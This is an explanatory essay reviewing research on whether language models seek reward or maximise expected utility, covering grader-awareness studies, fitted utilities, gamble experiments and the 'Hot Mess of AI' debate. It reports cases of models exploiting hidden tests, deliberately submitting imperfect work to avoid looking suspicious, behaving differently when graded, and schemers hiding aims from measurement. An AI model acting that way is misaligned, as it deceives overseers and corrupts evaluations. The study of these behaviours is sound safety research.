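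Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from newer models, mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Its card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model internally distinguishes easily exploited environments from others, and increasingly so as training goes on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that representing the grader helped the model score well, so selection during training could favour it.

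In another case, Claude Mythos Preview obtained answers it wasn't allowed to see and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This looks like weighing a higher score against the risk of getting caught, but it is only one example. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

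### Wanting reward or using it

Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers models that value reward for itself and models that use it to get something else, such as protection from further changes to their weights. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two. In the behavioural selection model's terms, a fitness-seeker and a schemer would both have a large grader gap, though their utility functions would be entirely different.

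Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argued over which of these o3 might be. One thought that only a model close to wanting reward in the current episode would follow such an obvious hint, because a schemer would hide its misalignment. A researcher who had worked on the environment replied that the checkpoint hadn't yet had any safety training, so nothing had taught it that looking misaligned would have bad consequences. The model might also have reasoned, probably correctly, that nobody would retrain it from scratch over a toy problem. The researcher doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, since it couldn't manage long tasks, but concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

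The experiments also don't show that the models value outcomes on one stable scale. In most of them, the model chooses between two options, and the researchers change which one the grader rewards. To show that a model maximises expected reward, they would also have to vary the size and probability of the rewards and check that its choices follow the product of the two. The toy environment comes closest, because in some versions the prompt said what percentage of answers would be checked for obedience to the user. The late checkpoint responded somewhat to this percentage but still sometimes followed the hint when a check was almost certain. The prompt didn't state the penalty for failing a check, so we can't work out what a maximiser would have done.

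Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular situations. A model might think about graders when writing code but rely on what usually pleases people when chatting. This pattern fits a kludge of separate habits at least as well as it fits a single scale for ranking outcomes.

Once people are using a model, there may be no grader. Redwood Research distinguishes models that would act as if they were still in training, however strong the evidence against it, from models that would give more weight to their other motives as they became more confident that training was over. The first kind might earn more reward, because it would never slack off during training because it wrongly thought training was over. But training would do little to favour the first kind if models in training are never as sure that training is over as they will be when people are using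 them.

The experiments also don't show that the models care about anything beyond the current episode. *Fitness-Seekers* proposes testing this by having developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training inside a sealed computer. A model that wanted only reward in the current episode would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew the developers would then refuse to release it, while a model that wanted lasting influence would not. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and o3's late checkpoint doubted even a plain warning that a person would read its reasoning.

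## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

The experiments on o3 did not establish whether a model values many different outcomes on one scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a scale by repeatedly asking language models which of two outcomes they would prefer and fitting a utility function to the answers. They concluded that language models have coherent values and that larger models increasingly resemble expected utility maximisers. If they are right, DragonGod was wrong about language models, the systems the objection relied on most.

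### From choices to fitted utilities

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only a letter as the answer. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, usually asking each question ten times.

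A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers used a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If outcome $x$ has mean utility $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

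Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the mean for $x$ is one unit higher and both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and the predicted chance that the language model chooses $x$ is about 76%. A computer searches for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed choices. The means are the fitted utilities.

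When a model has no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picks the same letter whichever outcome it labels. GPT-4o tends to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. They asked every question in both orders and counted the same letter both times as a 50-50 split. The fitted utilities then predicted other choices much better.

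That supports their reading, but "always A" could equally be a sign of incomplete preferences. Thornley's person with the egg and the album also has no favourite, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't create one. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model starts to choose it consistently. The study instead measures completeness by how decisive a model is, even though a forced choice always produces an answer.

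### Consistency and scale

If a model answered at random, its preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible ways to answer the three questions are circular. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of the sets they sampled. As models got larger, the fitted utilities also became steadily more accurate at predicting choices left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities changed little when the team translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, placed them in the middle of a long programming task, or added typing errors.

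The team could also predict the utilities from the models' internal numbers, using probes like those that found plans in the Sokoban network. The probes were more accurate in larger models. Unlike the Sokoban researchers, the team didn't change the internal numbers to see whether the choices changed.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated such figures by fitting a curve, $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country, then finding how many people in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. Because the curves are logarithmic, a modest difference in utility corresponds to a large ratio of lives. If $a$ is 0.5 for both countries and every utility has a standard deviation of 1, a ten-to-one rate means that the utilities of saving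 equal numbers of people from the two countries differ by 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15. A model with that gap would still choose the less favoured country about one time in five.

A consistent ranking also needn't belong to the model as a whole. To compare models with politicians, the team told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The correlation between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, while that between Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. This fits janus's view that goals belong to the characters a model plays. The utilities reported for a chat model may describe its usual assistant character, and a different prompt can bring out a character with a different ranking.

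### Whether lotteries are worth their average

A consistent ranking of guaranteed outcomes requires only complete and transitive preferences. An expected utility maximiser must also value each lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Suppose the fitted utility of receiving nothing is −1 and that of receiving 100 dollars is 1. A lottery with an even chance of each should then have a utility of 0. If the model's choices between this lottery and other outcomes imply a utility of −0.4, the error is 0.4.

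Mazeika and colleagues found that the average error shrank as models grew. It also shrank for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. For these events, the error correlated at −0.68 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

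This test bears most directly on maximising, and the trend supports the team's conclusion. But the test depends on the distances between fitted utilities, which come from how often a model's answers vary, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities get their distances from choices between gambles. If a model always prefers one outcome to another, we can infer the order of the two from its answers, but little about how far apart they are. Larger models' answers vary less, so the distances between widely separated outcomes depend more on the statistical model used to fit them. A falling average error also doesn't show that any model satisfies the formula closely.

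A related test covered situations that matter mainly for what they lead to. If one situation has a 70% chance of ending well and another has a 20% chance, a maximiser should value them at 0.7 and 0.2 on a scale where the good ending is 1 and the bad one is 0. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the rankings seem to reflect ordinary knowledge of cause and effect.

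Choices over time fit a single fixed scale less well. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, and this curve fitted larger models better. Suppose an agent divides any sum by $1 + 0.1t$, where $t$ is the delay in months. It prefers 1,000 dollars now to 1,080 in a month, because it values the later sum at 982. But it prefers 1,080 dollars in thirteen months to 1,000 in twelve, because it values these at 470 and 455. Twelve months later it will prefer the 1,000 dollars, though nothing but the date has changed. Such an agent maximises a utility function at each moment, but the function changes over time.

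Finally, the team asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that answer more than 60% of the time, which is good evidence that the rankings aren't just a product of the A-or-B format. But the choices are still hypothetical, and the model doesn't have to do anything to get the painting.

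### Gambles for money

Gambles for money are simpler to interpret because researchers can set every probability and prize. A model that maximises expected money should switch from the safe option to the gamble once the gamble has the higher average payout. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found almost exactly this in Qwen3-4B, a small model, when it reasoned in writing before answering. The model treated 100 dollars as worth about ten times as much as 10 dollars, took the stated probabilities at face value and weighed losses only slightly more heavily than gains.

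Other models are more cautious. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) reports that nine models, choosing between a gamble and a certain option, largely followed expected payouts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that followed them less closely. It took the gamble in 83.5% of cases when the gamble had the higher expected payout and in 10.8% when the gamble had the lower. When the expected payouts were equal, most models preferred the certain option. GPT-4o mini was an exception, and gambled more than half the time even when the gamble had the lower expected payout.

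Caution is compatible with maximising expected utility, since a second hundred dollars may be worth less to the chooser than the first. The same paper found that prospect theory was the best fit for eight of the nine models. Psychologists developed this theory to describe people, and it allows for a stronger dislike of losses and for distorted probabilities. The dislike of losses was weak and inconsistent in these models. Distorted probabilities would violate expected utility theory, but a good fit doesn't prove that a model distorts them, because prospect theory also captures a simple preference for certainty.

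*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gave twelve models choices between investments, each described by its expected return and how widely the return varies. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Their choices scored at or near the maximum for transitivity and for responding smoothly to small changes, and they almost never chose an investment that was worse in both respects. All twelve were averse to risk, to different degrees.

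The models were less consistent when the presentation changed. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. Economists call the second effect a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so these effects mattered only when two investments were nearly tied.

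### Testing the independence axiom

Testing the independence axiom requires a pair of related choices. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most people preferred 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000 dollars. Most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 dollars to a 25% chance of 3,000 dollars. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so no utility function fits both choices, as in Allais's example.

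This test is harder when choices vary from one occasion to the next, a problem that *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines. Suppose a maximiser's choices vary as the Thurstonian model assumes, by the same amount in both pairs, and it takes the certain 3,000 dollars 90% of the time. The difference in expected utility is only a quarter as large in the second pair, so it chooses the 25% chance of 3,000 dollars just 63% of the time. It will then show the apparent violation in about 34% of paired trials and the opposite pattern in only 6%, even though its underlying preferences obey the axiom. But this noise can't make it choose the chance of 4,000 dollars most of the time in the second pair. A majority switch, like the one Kahneman and Tversky found, is therefore much better evidence of a violation.

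Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering followed the axioms more closely than those that didn't. The team considered the models that didn't reason too inconsistent to be assigned a utility function. Buchanan and Foster got much better results from models that didn't reason first, perhaps because their models only had to compare two numbers for each investment.

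Qwen3-4B, the reasoning model, strongly preferred an even chance of winning to a gamble with unknown odds. This preference alone doesn't violate expected utility theory, since a maximiser that considers the two gambles equal can choose either. The model would violate the theory if it were willing to pay for the known chance no matter which outcome of the unknown gamble it could bet on.

The prompt can change a model's attitude to risk, which is a more serious problem for a fixed utility function. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to feel mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, a 2025 study of five models, compared the same decision in differently worded scenarios and as pure mathematics. It argues that models have picked up people's sensitivity to framing from human language.

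Researchers can also change a model's risk attitudes by altering its activations. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B choose between gambles 3,000 times and then found a pattern in its activations that predicted its preferences. Adding this pattern made the model more willing to take risks, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. This steering also changed how dangerous the model rated real activities. As with the two goals in the maze network, researchers can control something inside the model that influences its choices, but this doesn't show that the model multiplies values by probabilities.

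A reasoning model sometimes multiplies probabilities by values in its written reasoning. It then fits the definition of an explicit maximiser, at least while it answers that question. But a gamble with stated odds looks like a textbook exercise, and the model may calculate the expected payout because that is the usual way to solve one. The fitted utility may therefore reflect how the model solves maths problems more than its preferences.

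### Making outcomes better in seven steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write versions that were worse or better in a single respect, forming seven-step series with the original in the middle. They then checked the series with GPT-5.5 and kept 100.

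They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, asking 20 times for each pair and swapping the order half the time. This gave seven win rates for each combination of a series and a statement. Strict monotonicity is the share of these combinations in which the win rate never falls:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

A combination with win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% passes. If the fifth rate is 48% instead of 65%, the combination fails, even though the trend is clearly upwards. The measure is therefore very demanding. If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of avoiding a fall, independently of the others, only 53% of combinations would pass.

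| Model | Strict monotonicity, without reasoning | Strict monotonicity, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made every version of GPT-5.4 more consistent, and the smallest version with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. But reasoning made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Size didn't reliably predict consistency, since Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to copy larger ones may make them more consistent, but didn't test this.

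When comparing versions of the same outcome directly, the chat models chose the better one between 91% and 99% of the time, so the failures aren't due to models misjudging which version is better. A model may therefore choose version 5 over version 4, version 4 over some other statement, and that statement over version 5. These choices are circular, and in principle a dealer could exploit them.

Mazeika and colleagues' sampling method may explain why they found so few cycles, even though most of their models were older and weaker. They drew sets of three at random from 500 very different outcomes, and three such outcomes are rarely close in value. The seven-step test always compares close neighbours, where a small inconsistency is enough to reverse a choice. Both results are consistent with a model that ranks outcomes reliably when their values are far apart but unreliably when they are close.

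The measure can also be too lenient. A model that always rejects all seven versions passes, because its win rate stays at zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates were notably flat. A statistical test detected an upward trend in only 58% of its combinations when it reasoned, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had the lowest score of any chat model. Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from responding less to the changes.

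Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the models do have preferences of a kind. A curve that only rises fitted most of the win rates well, and an outcome's position in its series helped predict held-out choices. Consistency was lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, which they attribute to disagreement in the training text. This explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it, since only one series concerned religion and three personal freedom.

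### Offering models what they prefer

Even a model with a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes might never act to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by offering models their preferred outcomes as prizes for good work.

They first repeated the fitting procedure on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, either of people of various religions or nationalities or of various animals. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

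The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote two entries per task, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing what was at stake. The researchers used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

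| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won, ignoring ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plain request for effort added | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' essays, even when the gaps in utility were larger. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better essays than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing didn't change the result.

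These results are hard to explain if the models are maximising the fitted utilities. Suppose extra effort raises a maximiser's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, and the prize is worth $u$ more to it than no prize. Effort then gains $0.1u$, which is positive for a small prize as well as a large one. If the maximiser doesn't mind effort, it should therefore do its best for both prizes and write equally well for each. But these models weren't doing their best, since a plain request for effort improved their work. If it would rather avoid effort, it should work harder for the prize it values more, yet the models wrote equally well for both.

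One alternative explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. They did worse work when the prize was harmful, so they didn't simply ignore what was at stake. But training to avoid helping with harm could have produced that response without any belief that the prize was real. Zhou and Ackerman also caution that they didn't test the most advanced models, and that preferences might motivate models in other settings.

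Other behaviour does follow stated preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity is close to choosing between two outcomes, so the same learned opinions could produce both the stated preference and the recommendation. Writing a better essay to help a charity requires the model to connect its effort with a result that the task doesn't otherwise involve.

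Studies of games with payoffs have found similar results. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where no later moves could complicate the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves.

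### What would show that a ranking is a motive

A model's ranking of outcomes becomes a motive when the model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks higher. The most direct test is to change the model's beliefs about which action leads to which outcome and see whether it switches actions. Højmark and colleagues did this with beliefs about graders and found large effects in o3. Nobody has reported a similar result for the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, such as lives saved in different countries.

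To show that a model maximises expected utility, researchers would also have to vary the stakes, as they would to show that it maximises reward. If one outcome has twice the utility of another, the model should give up about as much for a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of the first as for a 20-point increase in the chance of the second. Researchers would have to estimate the utilities from a separate set of choices and find the same result across different prompts and tasks.

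Mazeika and colleagues can reply that they never relied on the forced choices alone. The lottery results and the answers to open questions both go beyond a ranking, and both improved with scale. The largest of their models date from 2024 or earlier, so if the trend held, newer models might maximise more strongly. They also said that their results didn't show current models resisting changes to their values. Their results best support the claim that large models have fairly stable opinions about what is better. But the incentive test used newer models, in which a growing tendency to maximise should have begun to appear, and found no sign of it.

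### Which stage of training produces the rankings

All of the models in *Utility Engineering* had already been tuned for chat, so the results can't show whether text prediction or later training produced their rankings. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suspect that this is because the models share training text. Tuning the models towards similar ideas of a good answer could have the same effect.

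The seven-step test comes closest to comparing a model before and after later training. GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% after text prediction alone, against 79.5% for the finished chat version without reasoning. Later training may create most of the consistency, but the gap could also reflect a difference in scoring. Ajayi and colleagues used the probabilities that the text-prediction version gave to each answer, but counted the chat version's written answers. Probabilities rarely tie exactly, so a combination could fail because of a fall too small to show up in repeated written answers. On their test for an upward trend, the text-prediction version scored higher, at 87.4% against 79.1%.

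In other comparisons, the researchers trained the models further themselves. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the answers that a simulated assembly of American citizens would choose. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of open questions on which it chose its highest-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to adopt attitudes to risk chosen in advance, and its choices matched them closely. Training can therefore give a model a particular utility function for one kind of question, but a model can also learn a new ranking without becoming more likely to act on it.

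Cullen and colleagues' shutdown experiments likewise compared models before and after training that the researchers added. None of these studies fits utilities to the same model before and after its developer's own preference tuning or training on graded tasks while scoring both versions the same way. Developers keep copies of their models from each stage, as OpenAI did with o3, so they could run this comparison.

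## Transformers trained to imitate an optimiser

A model's mistakes can also be evidence of what it pursues. A capable system that pursues the wrong thing should make the same kind of mistake each time, whereas the mistakes of a system with no steady aim should vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which kind of mistake language models make. They also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts something to minimise or maximise a number.

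### Learning to walk downhill

The optimiser looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b)$$

Here $b$ is the lowest point, and the matrix $A$ sets how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so the steepest downhill direction often doesn't point at $b$. The optimiser starts near $b$ and takes 4,096 steps of length 0.005, each in the steepest downhill direction.

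The team recorded 20,000 of these descents and wrote out each position, and the step that followed it, as a string of digits and signs. Transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million weights then learned to predict the step from the position, one token at a time. The models trained only on positions that the real optimiser had reached, so predicting a bad step did not change which position came next.

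In the test, each model predicted a step, a program added that step to the position, and the model predicted again from the new position. The team repeated this cycle 2,048 times from each of 4,096 starting points and compared the final positions with the lowest point.

The average squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The bias is the distance from the lowest point to the average final position, and the variance measures how widely the final positions scatter around that average. Suppose there is one variable, the lowest point is 0, and a small model's four runs end at 1, 2, 4 and 5. The average is 3, so the squared bias is 9. The variance is 2.5, and the total error is 11.5. If a larger model's runs end at −1, 0, 2 and 3, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is still 2.5. The total error falls to 3.5, but the share due to variance rises from 22% to 71%.

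Hägele and colleagues similarly found that larger models followed the optimiser's path for longer and ended closer to the lowest point, but that bias shrank much faster than variance as model size increased. They concluded that the models learn the correct objective before they learn to carry out long sequences of actions reliably.

A forum writer called RobertM questioned this conclusion in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the small models are biased because they are bad at predicting steps and so stall on the way down, and that nothing suggests they are aiming at some other point. David Johnston replied in the same discussion that the result is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, but he did not say how strong.

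The models always chose the most probable token, so the same starting point always led to the same final position, and all of the variance comes from differences between starting points. The imitated optimiser contributes some of this variance. Because its steps have a fixed length, it can't settle on the lowest point and keeps stepping around it. If those steps land evenly on all sides, a perfect copy would have no bias, and all of its error would count as variance. How much of the trend this explains depends on how close the largest models came to a perfect copy.

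### What the measure leaves out

The main measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* is the share of error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a test:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i)}$$

For programming tasks, the researchers scored each test as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, its average squared error on that test is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Variance's share of the error on a single test is therefore $p$. Over many tests, the share depends on how the failures are spread across them.

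Suppose two systems each face 100 tests:

| | Tests it passes half the time | Tests it always passes | Average failures per run | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| System B | 2 | 98 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

System A fails 40 times as often as system B, yet both have the same variance share. If system B always failed the same test and passed all the others, it would still fail once per run, but its variance share would be zero.

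RobertM pressed this point with the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors, and RobertM saw no reason to be reassured about its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, answered that this would be a much better position, because if such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would change from one run to the next. He made an exception for models trained directly towards a harmful goal.

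The reply is reasonable for the model's errors on the tested tasks. But the measure doesn't cover successful attempts, where a maximiser's steady purpose would mainly show.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, the researchers applied the measure to leading reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tests included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

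Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every task and leading model measured. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

More mistakes don't automatically mean a larger variance share, although one reader thought the result was obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes. On a single software test, failing more often makes the share smaller. On the software repairs, both the total error and the variance share rose as the models took more actions, so the failures must have become less consistent as well as more common.

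Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could still explain the trend. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had a much higher variance share.

Another critic argued that even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning makes models less consistent. A question may have one answer that a short argument can plausibly support, but several that a long argument can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The causation could also run the other way, if a model reasons for longer on the attempts where it happens to be unsure.

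Letting models reason for longer, using the developers' own settings, improved accuracy and usually reduced the variance share slightly. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance share much more. Averaging $E$ answers cuts the variance to about $1/E$ of its original size and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

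The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, the variance share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. RobertM noted that for Google's Gemma 3 models the share fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest, and accused the paper of emphasising the exceptions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. He said he had concluded only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less random, and the evidence supports that weaker claim.

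### Whether optimisers are vanishingly rare

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent behaviour. They argue that before reinforcement learning, language models are dynamical systems but not optimisers, and that developers have to train them to act as optimisers. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a swinging pendulum. A language model writing text is one too, since each new token depends on the text so far.

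In support, they point out that systems that optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A dynamical system drawn at random would almost certainly not be an optimiser, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 would almost certainly not be exactly 0.5, although both are possible. They add in their blog post that the number of conditions a system must meet to make steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe its state.

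The argument works only if the loss is fixed in advance, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Even then, it proves less than it seems to. RobertM published a reply, written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, pointing out that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Language models do both, because training pushes a system towards behaviour that scores well rather than drawing one at random.

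Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the reply and said his point was that nearly every useful property of a dynamical system has measure zero, so developers have to work hard to get any of them. But this gives no reason to think that optimising is harder to train than any other useful property, and AI companies are working hard to build systems that complete long, difficult tasks.

It also concerns only perfect optimisers. A random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5 but a 2% chance of falling between 0.49 and 0.51, and systems that come close to optimising may likewise be less rare than perfect optimisers. AlphaZero only approximates the best move, yet it beat a champion chess program.

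### Consistent errors and steady purposes

The paper grew out of an earlier proposal closer to DragonGod's question. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and tested the idea by asking a small group of scientists for their judgments. Some ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence. Others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well "a single fixed utility function" could explain an entity's behaviour. Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent.

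The survey records opinions, and the six people who ranked coherence disagreed widely. The instructions also combined having one simple goal with not undermining oneself, so a rater could reasonably rank someone who pursues many interests efficiently as either high or low.

*The Hot Mess of AI* reported this survey alongside its own measurements, although the two concern different things. After RobertM's criticism, a reply on the authors' behalf conceded that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post explains that the measure is separate from how often models fail. The paper still includes the measure-zero argument and predicts that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they probably won't be pursuing a stable goal.

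That prediction doesn't follow from the measurements, because a system can make consistent errors without having a stable goal. For example, a broken program might give the same wrong answer to every question. The CoinRun agents repeatedly ran past the coin, but they didn't choose their actions using their own estimates of future reward.

A system with a steady purpose can also produce inconsistent results. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its honesty would seem random to anyone who pooled those attempts without knowing its beliefs. A participant in the discussion of RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours one move becomes predictable, so an excellent player's moves vary from game to game.

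The same difficulty affects models that hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein said that a model scheming towards an unwanted outcome would reach it consistently, so its failures would count as bias. But in an exchange with David Johnston, RobertM argued that a scheming model would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. Its only visible errors would be ordinary mistakes, which might well be random. Researchers could detect a schemer with this measure only if they tested it in a situation where it acted on its real aim.

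The small transformers are weak evidence about whether training produces expected utility maximisers. Their loss rewarded them only for copying each step, not for reaching the lowest point. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the final position would have penalised drifting off course, so it might have produced more reliable optimisers. The models also saw only their current position, not the function, so they could learn which way to step from each position on one bowl-shaped function without calculating its value. If the researchers had moved the lowest point, the models would presumably have kept heading for the old one. And because the task involves no chance, even a perfect copy of the optimiser would not need to weigh outcomes by probability.

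Training on graded tasks doesn't favour consistent failures over random ones either, because only the pass rate affects the expected reward. As Sohl-Dickstein noted, developers work to reduce the total error of their systems, not to change its mix of bias and variance.

Unlike other errors, those caused by a flawed reward become more consistent with training. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers specify the objective badly, the resulting bias will dominate as models grow more capable and their other errors disappear. For example, a model that learns to pass tests by editing them will do so more reliably the longer it trains.

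## What the most profitable AI systems do, in 2022 and in 2026

DragonGod claimed in 2022 that the most economically important AI systems were not agents, let alone expected utility maximisers. Language models, the obvious examples, earned little that year. The highest-earning AI systems selected which advertisements and posts people saw. According to their 2022 annual reports, Google earned about 224 billion dollars from advertising, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about 114 billion. Machine learning helped select who saw which ad, though it wasn't responsible for all of that money.

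### How an ad wins its place

Google's *The ad auction* describes what happens when someone searches for "pizza delivery". Google's system finds the ads that match the search, removes those that are ineligible or fall below a minimum quality, and orders the rest by Ad Rank, which combines each advertiser's bid with the quality of its ad and web page, among other things. The system also uses the expected click-through rate, the probability that someone who sees the ad will click on it. A pizzeria with a good ad can therefore win a higher position than a rival that bids more, and pay less for it.

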